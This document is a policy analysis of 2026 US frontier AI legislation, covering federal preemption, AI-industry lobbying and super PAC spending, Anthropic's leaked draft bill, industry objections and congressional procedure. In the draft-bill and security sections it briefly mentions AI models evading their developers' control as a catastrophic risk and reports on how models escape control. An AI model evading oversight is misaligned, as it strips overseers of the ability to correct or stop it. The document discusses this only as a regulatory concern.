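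If federal law sets a floor, which state rules survive depends on whether courts compare whole laws or single provisions. SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on reporting deadlines but stronger on misleading statements. If a court had to decide whether SB 53 as a whole is "more protective", a company could argue that its longer reporting deadline means the entire law is preempted. The bill should refer to "a provision of State law" and protect provisions that are "at least as protective" as the federal ones. If the bill required them to be "more protective", New York's 72-hour rule might be preempted because it only equals the federal rule.

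### Deciding what to accept

A group that wants transparency can easily reject a moratorium with no federal standard, because it would gain nothing. The other choices depend on the group's priorities and expectations. The July trade is fairly good for a group that cares only about incident reporting, because the federal rule would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which California's rule probably didn't cover. Permanent preemption is a bad trade for a group that expects states to pass much tougher laws by 2029, even if the federal duties are better than today's state ones.

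The disagreement is largely about whether a state or Congress is more likely to pass the next strong law. States enacted three frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026, and Congress enacted none, which favors the states. But two of those three legislatures dropped mandatory audits, and no state can build a national testing agency.

The timing of preemption also needs attention, because Section 9 would take effect on enactment, while large developers would have at least a year after that to publish their federal frameworks. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its framework requirement, and no federal requirement would replace it until at least July 2028. The June draft had a related flaw. It would have ended CAISI's authority as federal overseer after three years, so states would have regained their powers at that point.

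A court challenge could leave a permanent gap in the law. If a judge ruled that the federal duty to publish risk assessments violated the First Amendment but left section 9 in force, states could not replace that duty with a more carefully drafted law. A severability clause, though otherwise useful, makes this outcome more likely.

Democratic control of Congress from January makes a floor a realistic opening request. But Republican senators can still filibuster a bill and Trump can veto it, so a group should settle its fallback before the sponsors have to settle theirs. One possible fallback is to accept section 9's three subjects and add:

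> Subsection (b) shall apply only to frontier developers. For each Covered Subject Area, it shall take effect on the date by which those developers must comply with the corresponding duty in this Act, and shall expire three years after that date. It shall not apply while a court order prevents enforcement of that duty.

Companies will object most to the expiry date, because they want to know what rules they will face in five years. That concern is reasonable, and a group could offer a longer period in exchange for the other two sentences. The group should be more reluctant to give up the expiry date altogether, because without one the companies would have little reason to renegotiate when the federal duties need updating.

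## Dealing with industry lobbying and objections

The companies that would fight an expiry date on preemption have enough lobbyists to do so in every office on Capitol Hill. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. That is about three for every five members of Congress. The Center for AI Policy had about six full-time employees for all its congressional work.

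### Lobbying budgets

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company. A charity that tax law limits to $250,000 of lobbying a year would reach that limit in about four days if it spent at Meta's rate.

Companies that work only on AI spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, and more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending for that quarter at $3.17 million, which leaves about $1.2 million for OpenAI. The amounts for Alphabet and Nvidia in the table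 are older and come from a list that Tech Oversight took from Issue One.

| Organization | Latest confirmed quarterly amount | Quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | Third, 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | First, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million | Second, 2026 |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | First, 2026 |
| OpenAI | About $1.2 million | Second, 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Unconfirmed | |
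| Safety groups | Unconfirmed | |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, up 23 percent from the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a government watchdog. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, more than the press figures allow, so POGO probably counted the filings differently.

These tallies leave out the safety groups and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Each files the same quarterly reports as Meta if it has registered to lobby. An advocate should check the public database for those reports before she tells an aide how much companies outspend her side.

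The totals also don't show how much money goes toward fighting transparency laws. As Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) pointed out, the biggest companies also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and copyright, and a lobbying report doesn't break down spending by issue. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since some of Anthropic's money pays for lobbyists who ask for more regulation.

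### Campaign money and its results

A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) explains how two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

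Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and another $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the network's nonprofit from spending the money on elections. This condition has limited effect, because a large gift for other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

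The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on primaries, and $21.3 million of that went to a single House race in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent even more supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, noted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future didn't celebrate, and said, "I think they know they were not responsible for it."

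The general election went badly for both networks. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. This was the most the industry spent on a competitive race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

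White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. But this count combines two industries, and AI groups supplied less than a third of the $250 million. Opposition to data centers probably affected the results too. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits it with helping Democrats in several important races.

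The money may still influence Congress, because winning close races is only one purpose of such spending. A member who watched a super PAC spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and money spent on a safe seat can earn the goodwill of someone who will vote on AI for years. Nobody can measure either effect until the new Congress starts voting. Some evidence against the deterrent effect comes from Utah, where Republican Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop a state AI transparency bill, criticized AI money in the campaign, and won a state senate seat.

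A charity can't take part in elections, and campaign money is a poor subject for a meeting about a bill. But advocates can give nervous members political cover, such as a list of local employers who support the bill or an endorsement from a group their party trusts.

### What studies have found about tactics

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering officials toward some subjects and away from others), thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. The experts worried that these tactics would produce weak regulation or none. The study recorded their opinions, so it can't show how often the tactics worked.

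Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The center argues that they copied the crypto industry, which combined heavy campaign spending with lobbying to hold off regulation. The center wants stricter campaign finance rules, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but donation records support the comparison.

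Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's investigation, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

Small groups can do more to counter industry's control of information than its other tactics. If an aide's only source on model testing is a company that makes models, a researcher who answers questions promptly gives the office a second source. Groups can also work together to get information from the government. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the Trump administration to publish details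 of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework.

### Where the companies disagree

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". The same day Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, published a four-part strategy: lobbying Congress for mandatory national requirements, supporting some state laws, writing industry standards with other developers, and building international standards. He added that OpenAI would support international standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

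An advocate can quote that email to any member who thinks the whole industry opposes regulation, but she should not assume that OpenAI will support her bill. Its president helps fund a network that wants light regulation, and the company could favor mandatory requirements in general while fighting the deadlines, audits and penalties in a bill. She can ask OpenAI's lobbyists whether they support a specific section of the FRONTIER Act and, if not, what wording they would accept.

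Anthropic has backed several state safety laws, including two in California. In June it published a framework that called for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block dangerous releases. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless a "rigorous" federal law replaces them, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

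A bill can stall even when one company supports it. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl News report that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Some safety groups also objected to the bill because they wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. Negotiators may therefore hear opposite complaints from people who all say they support AI safety, so an advocate should explain exactly where her request differs from Anthropic's.

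### Anthropic's draft bill

In 2026 Anthropic quietly gave congressional offices a draft bill based on its June framework. Politico obtained the text and published it on October 16. Much of it would please a transparency group, because developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Hashim criticized the draft severely but found its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

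The argument was mostly about three other parts of the draft.

#### Evaluators

Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess a company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The July FRONTIER Act has a similar rule on payment but requires a license for the organizations that judge the largest developers' safeguards. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

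#### The court test

Under the Anthropic draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

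Suppose an evaluator finished its work on a Monday and concluded that a released model could help someone make a biological weapon within days. The evaluator would have until Thursday to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare and file its own case. The model could stay on sale until the judge ruled. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could halt the model before having to defend the order.

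The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin complained that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This flaw in the wording is less serious than the delay, and perhaps smaller than it sounds, since Commerce could not bring a case without proving a catastrophic risk.

Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June, so it understandably wanted a judge involved. But quick court review of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give companies most of the same protection.

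#### Preemption

Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure of AI risk, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, while preserving child-safety and civil-rights laws. The FRONTIER Act covers similar subjects. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

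Under these provisions, if evaluators turned out to be lenient, Commerce couldn't raise their standards and states couldn't pass stricter rules, so only another act of Congress could fix the problem. Anthropic itself had asked in June for a rigorous federal law before any preemption, and a law that lets evaluators certify themselves is hard to call rigorous.

#### The company's defense

Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer defense from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. He said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework in legislative form, that the company had shared the text with only a few offices, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He added that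 some of the company's ideas, such as those on slowing AI development, were too new to have been turned into bill text.

Congressional offices often ask outside groups for text, so this account is plausible. But it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection that a company circulates a bill to show Congress what it is asking for. An office that starts with a weak draft will treat every stronger provision as an addition that someone has to justify.

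*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October 20 Anthropic had admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. In early December, Dario Amodei said that he had not read the text and thought the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account is awkward to reconcile with the company's October statement that Congress should act on the draft.

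Within four days, public criticism produced a promise to rewrite the draft, which is faster than most lobbying. But critics could respond only because someone leaked the text. Advocates who meet an office working on AI should ask whether any company has supplied wording, and offer to compare that wording line by line with the existing bills. The office may refuse to share it, but might still accept a list of provisions to watch for.

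### Small companies, incumbents and China

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argue in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy is now the greatest threat to technology start-ups. A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small companies most. This is a strong argument against some state laws on the use of AI, which can cover any business that buys hiring software.

The objection that regulation burdens small companies is much weaker against the frontier bills, because few small companies can afford to train a frontier model. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach the 10^26 threshold. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. Spending $600,000 a year on two people to write the company's transparency reports and handle incidents would add about 0.4 percent to that cost.

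This reply will become less convincing as computation gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same training run will cost about $35 million in 2030, and ordinary start-ups may be doing it. An advocate can point out that the July bill would let Commerce raise the threshold, and that the duty to publish a safety framework has separate revenue and spending tests.

A related objection is that big AI companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of this motive.

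The suspicion is reasonable, though more so for some duties than for others. If an annual audit cost $5 million, that would be less than a hundredth of 1 percent of revenue for a company taking in $17 billion a quarter, but about 8 percent for one taking in $60 million a year. An incident report costs little by comparison, and a company without incidents doesn't have to file any. Sponsors can reduce the advantage to large companies by giving smaller ones a simpler audit, or by imposing the hardest duties only on the largest, as the July bill does with licensed assessments.

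Anthropic has commercial interests, but so do OpenAI's president and investors, who fund the campaign for lighter rules. A better test of a provision than its backers' motives is whether it would make sense if no company had asked for it. Whistleblower protection easily passes this test, but allowing self-certified evaluators does not.

Senator Ted Cruz argued at a hearing in May 2025 that the United States would beat China by innovating faster, not by copying European regulation. This objection is strongest against licensing, which could delay the release of a finished model for months. A requirement to publish test results would cause some delay, but only for companies that haven't already run the tests. Advocates should say openly that they think this delay is worthwhile.

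Chinese developers also face regulatory paperwork. Since August 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public. These rules mostly concern political content, so they don't show that China takes catastrophic risk seriously. Cruz's position has also changed, and by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block some models.

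Chinese engineers could still learn something from published reports, particularly if the reports explain how a developer made a model better at dangerous tasks. A bill can avoid this by requiring developers to disclose what they tested and what risks they found, but not their training methods.

### Open-weight models, trade secrets and security

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that make it work. Researchers and small companies rely on such models because they can study and change them without permission. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 would damage this work. The bill would have held developers responsible for what others did with their models and required them to be able to shut the models down, which is impossible for a copy on someone else's computer.

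Li's objection applies fully to the AI Kill Switch Act unless its sponsors make an exception for downloaded copies. It has little bearing on transparency, since the developer of an open-weight model can describe its tests as easily as any other developer. That developer can't see what users do with their copies, but the July bill requires a report only once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

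People who modify open-weight models have a better reason to worry. Suppose a company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and a university downloads it and adds 2 × 10^24 more, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If a law counts the total, the university might have to comply as a frontier developer after doing about 2 percent of the computation. Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. Congress could copy that rule.

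Companies cite trade secrets in almost every dispute over disclosure, including xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data law. A competitor could learn a lot from a detailed list of data sources, but it would learn much less from the date and effects of a security failure, or from a statement that a model passed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons. Advocates can therefore accept redactions for training methods and still refuse them for test results.

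Security details need more care, because publishing a weakness can help attackers. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule makes listed companies disclose serious cyberattacks within four business days. They must describe the attack and its likely effect on the business, but they can leave out technical details that would hinder their response. The Attorney General can also delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

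Sending the details only to government is safer, but hackers could still steal them. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept security assessments of chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that they took any, but reports on how AI models escape control would tempt hackers at least as much. A company that raises this risk deserves a specific answer, such as a proposal to require Commerce to encrypt the reports and delete technical details it no longer needs.

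### Whether disclosure changes behavior

The hardest objection for a transparency group to answer is that companies will publish their documents and carry on as before. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the general case against disclosure laws in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that legislators like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, but that most people don't read what companies disclose and can't use it if they do.

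Research on other industries gives a more mixed picture. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, studied a US law that made listed mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law only moved them to where investors would see them. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to mines the law didn't cover. Productivity also fell by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the companies changed how they worked.

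*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) found something similar in Massachusetts. Large water suppliers that had to mail customers a report on contamination reduced their violations of drinking-water rules by 30 to 44 percent. Households couldn't easily switch suppliers, so embarrassment or fear of complaints may have been enough to cause the drop.

Other results on disclosure should make advocates cautious. A famous study credited restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles with cutting hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20 percent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reexamined the data and found no clear effect after accounting for a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the comparison. Disclosure can also do harm. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan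 and Satterthwaite, 2003) found that when New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients, surgeons and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients, which left sicker patients worse off.

An AI company could do the same by avoiding the tests its model is likely to fail. Requiring specific tests would help prevent this, as would auditing whether the company ran them. The mining study also suggests asking Congress to make listed AI companies include audit findings and reported incidents in their annual financial reports, which would cost little. Most chatbot users will never read a safety framework, but investors who dislike what they read in a financial report can sell their shares.

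None of these studies shows that disclosure would prevent an AI catastrophe. Mines and water suppliers have injuries and violations every year, so researchers could count them before and after the law changed. Catastrophes are too rare to count that way, and a developer that makes fewer small mistakes may still make a very large one. An advocate can honestly tell an aide that disclosure has changed what companies do in some industries, and that it worked better when someone with power over the company read the disclosures.

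## Getting a bill to a vote

Even a bill that answers industry's objections can die because nobody schedules a vote on it. AI bills have public support. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI systems. But that figure doesn't show whether voters would prefer the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act, or would punish a member of Congress for passing neither.

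A bill with support from both parties usually has only a few supporters in each. The July FRONTIER Act had six sponsors among the House's 435 members. A leader who brings such a bill to a vote may publicly divide the majority party over a bill that the other chamber might ignore. The leader risks very little by leaving it in committee.

### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
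|---|---|---|
| June 4, 2026 | Sponsors release the discussion draft | |
| July 23, 2026 | Sponsors introduce H.R. 9925 | 49 |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan releases a summary of the revision | 119 |
| January 3, 2027 | Unpassed bills lapse | 45 |

The sponsors controlled the timing until July 23, but after that they depended on other people's schedules. The House and Senate were not both in Washington again until mid-September, according to ABC News' *Military funding, AI and more* (2026). The House left again within days and did not return until after the election (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). Lobbying in October therefore could not have produced a House vote. Advocates should plan around the published House and Senate calendars and have bill text, cosponsors and endorsements ready before members return.

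Members of Congress have released three major frontier AI proposals since the election, but press coverage through December 4 mentions no markup or floor vote on any of them. According to Hashim and colleagues, much of Congress's attention in early December went to hearings where members of both parties questioned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China. Congress can still pass a bipartisan law when its leaders want one. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

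Bills reintroduced after January 3 will get new numbers and committee referrals, and cosponsors will have to sign up again. Committees that approved any of the eleven bills this summer will have to vote on them again. Sponsors can still use the old text and hearing transcripts. In December, an advocate can ask each returning cosponsor to commit to the new version, and can look for replacements for those leaving Congress.

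### Getting out of committee

A bill that goes to two House committees may need only one markup. The Speaker normally names one committee as primary and can give the other a deadline. The second committee's chair can also waive consideration of the bill, usually in exchange for a letter confirming that the committee keeps its jurisdiction over the subject. An advocate can ask the second committee's staff which lines of the bill worry them, then tell the sponsor before the first markup.

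Narrow bills advance more easily. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI already existed, while the FRONTIER Act would create a new regulator and impose duties on some of the country's richest companies.

The Senate talks show how quickly a broader bill can get stuck. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the session between the election and the new Congress.

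A committee chair has good reason to wait for agreement, because a bill that leaves committee on a party-line vote probably can't get 60 votes on the Senate floor. The senators disagreed about who would run the safety tests, so a group could help them more by drafting two workable answers than by sending another letter of support.

Members can also go around a committee. In the House, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to force a vote on a bill that has spent 30 legislative days in committee. Members of the majority rarely sign, because it means defying their own leaders. But in November 2025 a petition forced a vote on a bill to release the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, and the House passed it 427 to 1. In the Senate, the majority leader can put a bill on the calendar without sending it to committee.

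### The House floor

Leaders' control of floor time was the main obstacle in September 2026. Saxena reported that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer and that none had reached the floor by September 17.

Pressure for votes rose sharply that month, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of existential risks from their companies' products. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their evaluation bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In a September 16 letter to House leaders, ten members called the recent incidents "warning shots". But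 Johnson had already signaled that the House wouldn't act on AI before the recess, and had warned Congress not to "smother American innovation".

On the day of that letter, the House did pass a bill on the energy costs of AI data centers, by 417 to 3 (Scott, 2026, *House Votes 417-3 To Make AI Data Centers Cover Their Own Energy*). The bill is fairly mild, since it would only require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, called the subject a flashpoint before the midterms. Members of both parties could tell voters that they had done something about electricity bills.

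Leaders had a reasonable excuse for not bringing the FRONTIER Act to a vote. It was less than eight weeks old, and House Democrats' own AI commission had rejected the draft it came from. They didn't have that excuse for the eleven bills that committees had already approved.

An advocate who wants floor time should find out which leaders object and why. For a bill with wide support, she can ask the committee chair to request a vote under suspension of the rules, and give the chair a list of members who have promised to vote yes. If all 435 members vote, the bill needs 290 votes to pass. Promises from majority-party members matter most. Seven Democrats and three Republicans signed the September letter, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Republicans controlled the House at the time, so ten more Republican signatures would probably have helped more than fifty more Democratic ones.

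It also helps to have a bill drafted before a crisis. Solender points out that Congress most often works across party lines after one, and gives the 2022 gun safety law as an example. President Biden signed that law 32 days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. If a group starts drafting only after a serious AI incident, Congress may have already chosen someone else's text by the time the group finishes.

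### The Senate and the president

A senator can test support for a bill quickly by asking for unanimous consent. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to do this on September 16 for a bill requiring a kill switch controlled by AI companies. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the post-election session too. Even a failed request can show supporters whose concerns they need to address.

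Without unanimous consent, supporters need 60 votes in the Senate. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) published a letter saying that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats in the new Senate, which would leave them at least four short. At least six Republican senators have sponsored AI safety or transparency measures: Hawley, Kennedy, Grassley, Britt, Lankford and Todd Young of Indiana. But the measures they have supported range from a kill switch to whistleblower protection, and a senator who supports one of these may not support independent audits. An advocate should ask each office which duties the senator would vote for.

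Floor time is also scarce in the Senate. Ending debate on a contested bill can take most of a week, and sometimes supporters must do it twice, once to take up the bill and once to bring it to a final vote. A majority leader will rarely spend that long on a bill that might narrowly fail.

The two chambers can avoid a separate negotiation over the final text if one passes the other's bill unchanged, as the House did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The SAFE AI Act so far has only House sponsors, so its supporters could look for a senator to introduce the same text. If each chamber writes its own bill, differences such as whether to require a license before release could take months to settle.

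President Trump's position is hard to predict. On September 14 he wrote that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", yet within weeks his administration created a task force on advanced AI. If he vetoed a bill and every senator voted, an override would need 67 votes, or 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans.

The president can also kill a bill at the end of a Congress by not signing it, because an unsigned bill dies if Congress adjourns for good before his ten days to act run out. Sundays don't count toward the ten days, so any bill that reaches him after December 22 could die this way when the 119th Congress ends.

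### Attaching the duties to a larger bill

Supporters of a stand-alone bill like the FRONTIER Act could also try to attach some or all of it to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass.

| | Stand-alone bill | Annual defense bill | Spending bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text | Sponsors and committees of jurisdiction | Armed Services leaders, usually with those committees' consent | Appropriators and party leaders |
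| Chance of a floor vote | Low without leaders' support | Very high | Very high, often after delays |
| Best use | A full set of duties and penalties | A testing office or a short reporting duty | Money for CAISI, or a short duty in a year-end package |
| Main risk | It never gets a vote | Negotiators remove it or add preemption | Limits on how agencies spend money usually last only a year |

Attaching a provision to a larger bill solves the problem of floor time, but advocates still have to persuade the committees. Armed Services leaders are reluctant to accept a provision if the chair who has jurisdiction over it objects, so an advocate would probably need support from Energy and Commerce.

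The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the closest precedent for federal incident reporting, passed as part of a large spending bill. Negotiators had left it out of the defense bill three months earlier, in December 2021. Congress also enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of the defense bill for 2021. Trump vetoed that bill for unrelated reasons and Congress overrode him, so a provision attached to a popular bill can become law even over a president's veto.

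It is probably too late to add AI provisions to the current defense bill. In October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated December 8, has a section on a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from both chambers have agreed on the text. Its nine divisions include separate acts on the State Department, water projects and forests. None of the division titles mentions AI, but the one titled "Other Matters" could still contain AI provisions, so advocates should search the full text.

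A group that wants a reporting requirement in the next defense bill should approach Armed Services members by early spring 2027, before the committees write their versions. If a committee leaves the requirement out, a supportive member can offer it as a floor amendment, though in the House the Rules Committee normally decides which amendments get a vote. By autumn the group would depend on a few negotiators working in private.

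Proposals close to the bill's subject are easier to justify including, so limits on the military's own AI fit better than rules for commercial developers. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, for example, asked Congress to use this year's bill to set such limits.

Some argue that Congress should pass a "clean" defense bill, without unrelated provisions. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) makes this case against new rules on AI chips. The objection is fair, because members get little chance to debate one provision in a bill they feel they have to pass. State officials and safety groups fought an attempt to preempt state AI laws through the defense bill in 2025. If they attach audit requirements to the next one, opponents will probably bring that up.

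### Democratic control and the select committee dispute

From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings, markups and floor votes. Maria Cantwell of Washington, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, may replace Cruz as chair. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her six-point October plan. Under the plan, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Earlier in the year she cosponsored a bill that relied on voluntary testing standards, so her position has become much stricter.

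Cantwell was not part of the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, so compromises from those talks may not survive if she becomes chair. But Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60, and Cruz has called for a federal standard to deal with a "patchwork" of state laws. Advocates should therefore keep meeting Republican staff.

Trump's appointees will still run the agencies that enforce any new law. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress enacted in the 2021 defense bill, required many companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all US companies. Sponsors of an AI bill can reduce this risk by writing the main duties into the statute, giving agencies little power to grant exemptions, and letting state attorneys general sue.

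Senate Democrats disagree about whether to create a special committee for AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported in September that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wants a bipartisan select committee to coordinate policy. Senator Gallego's office proposed a similar committee with a very broad list of subjects, from national security and jobs to elections and energy.

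The idea of a select committee then became part of the contest for majority leader. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, suggesting one that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees". Van Hollen answered with a different plan. He would move existing bipartisan bills, create a joint committee with the House, and strengthen oversight by existing committees, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

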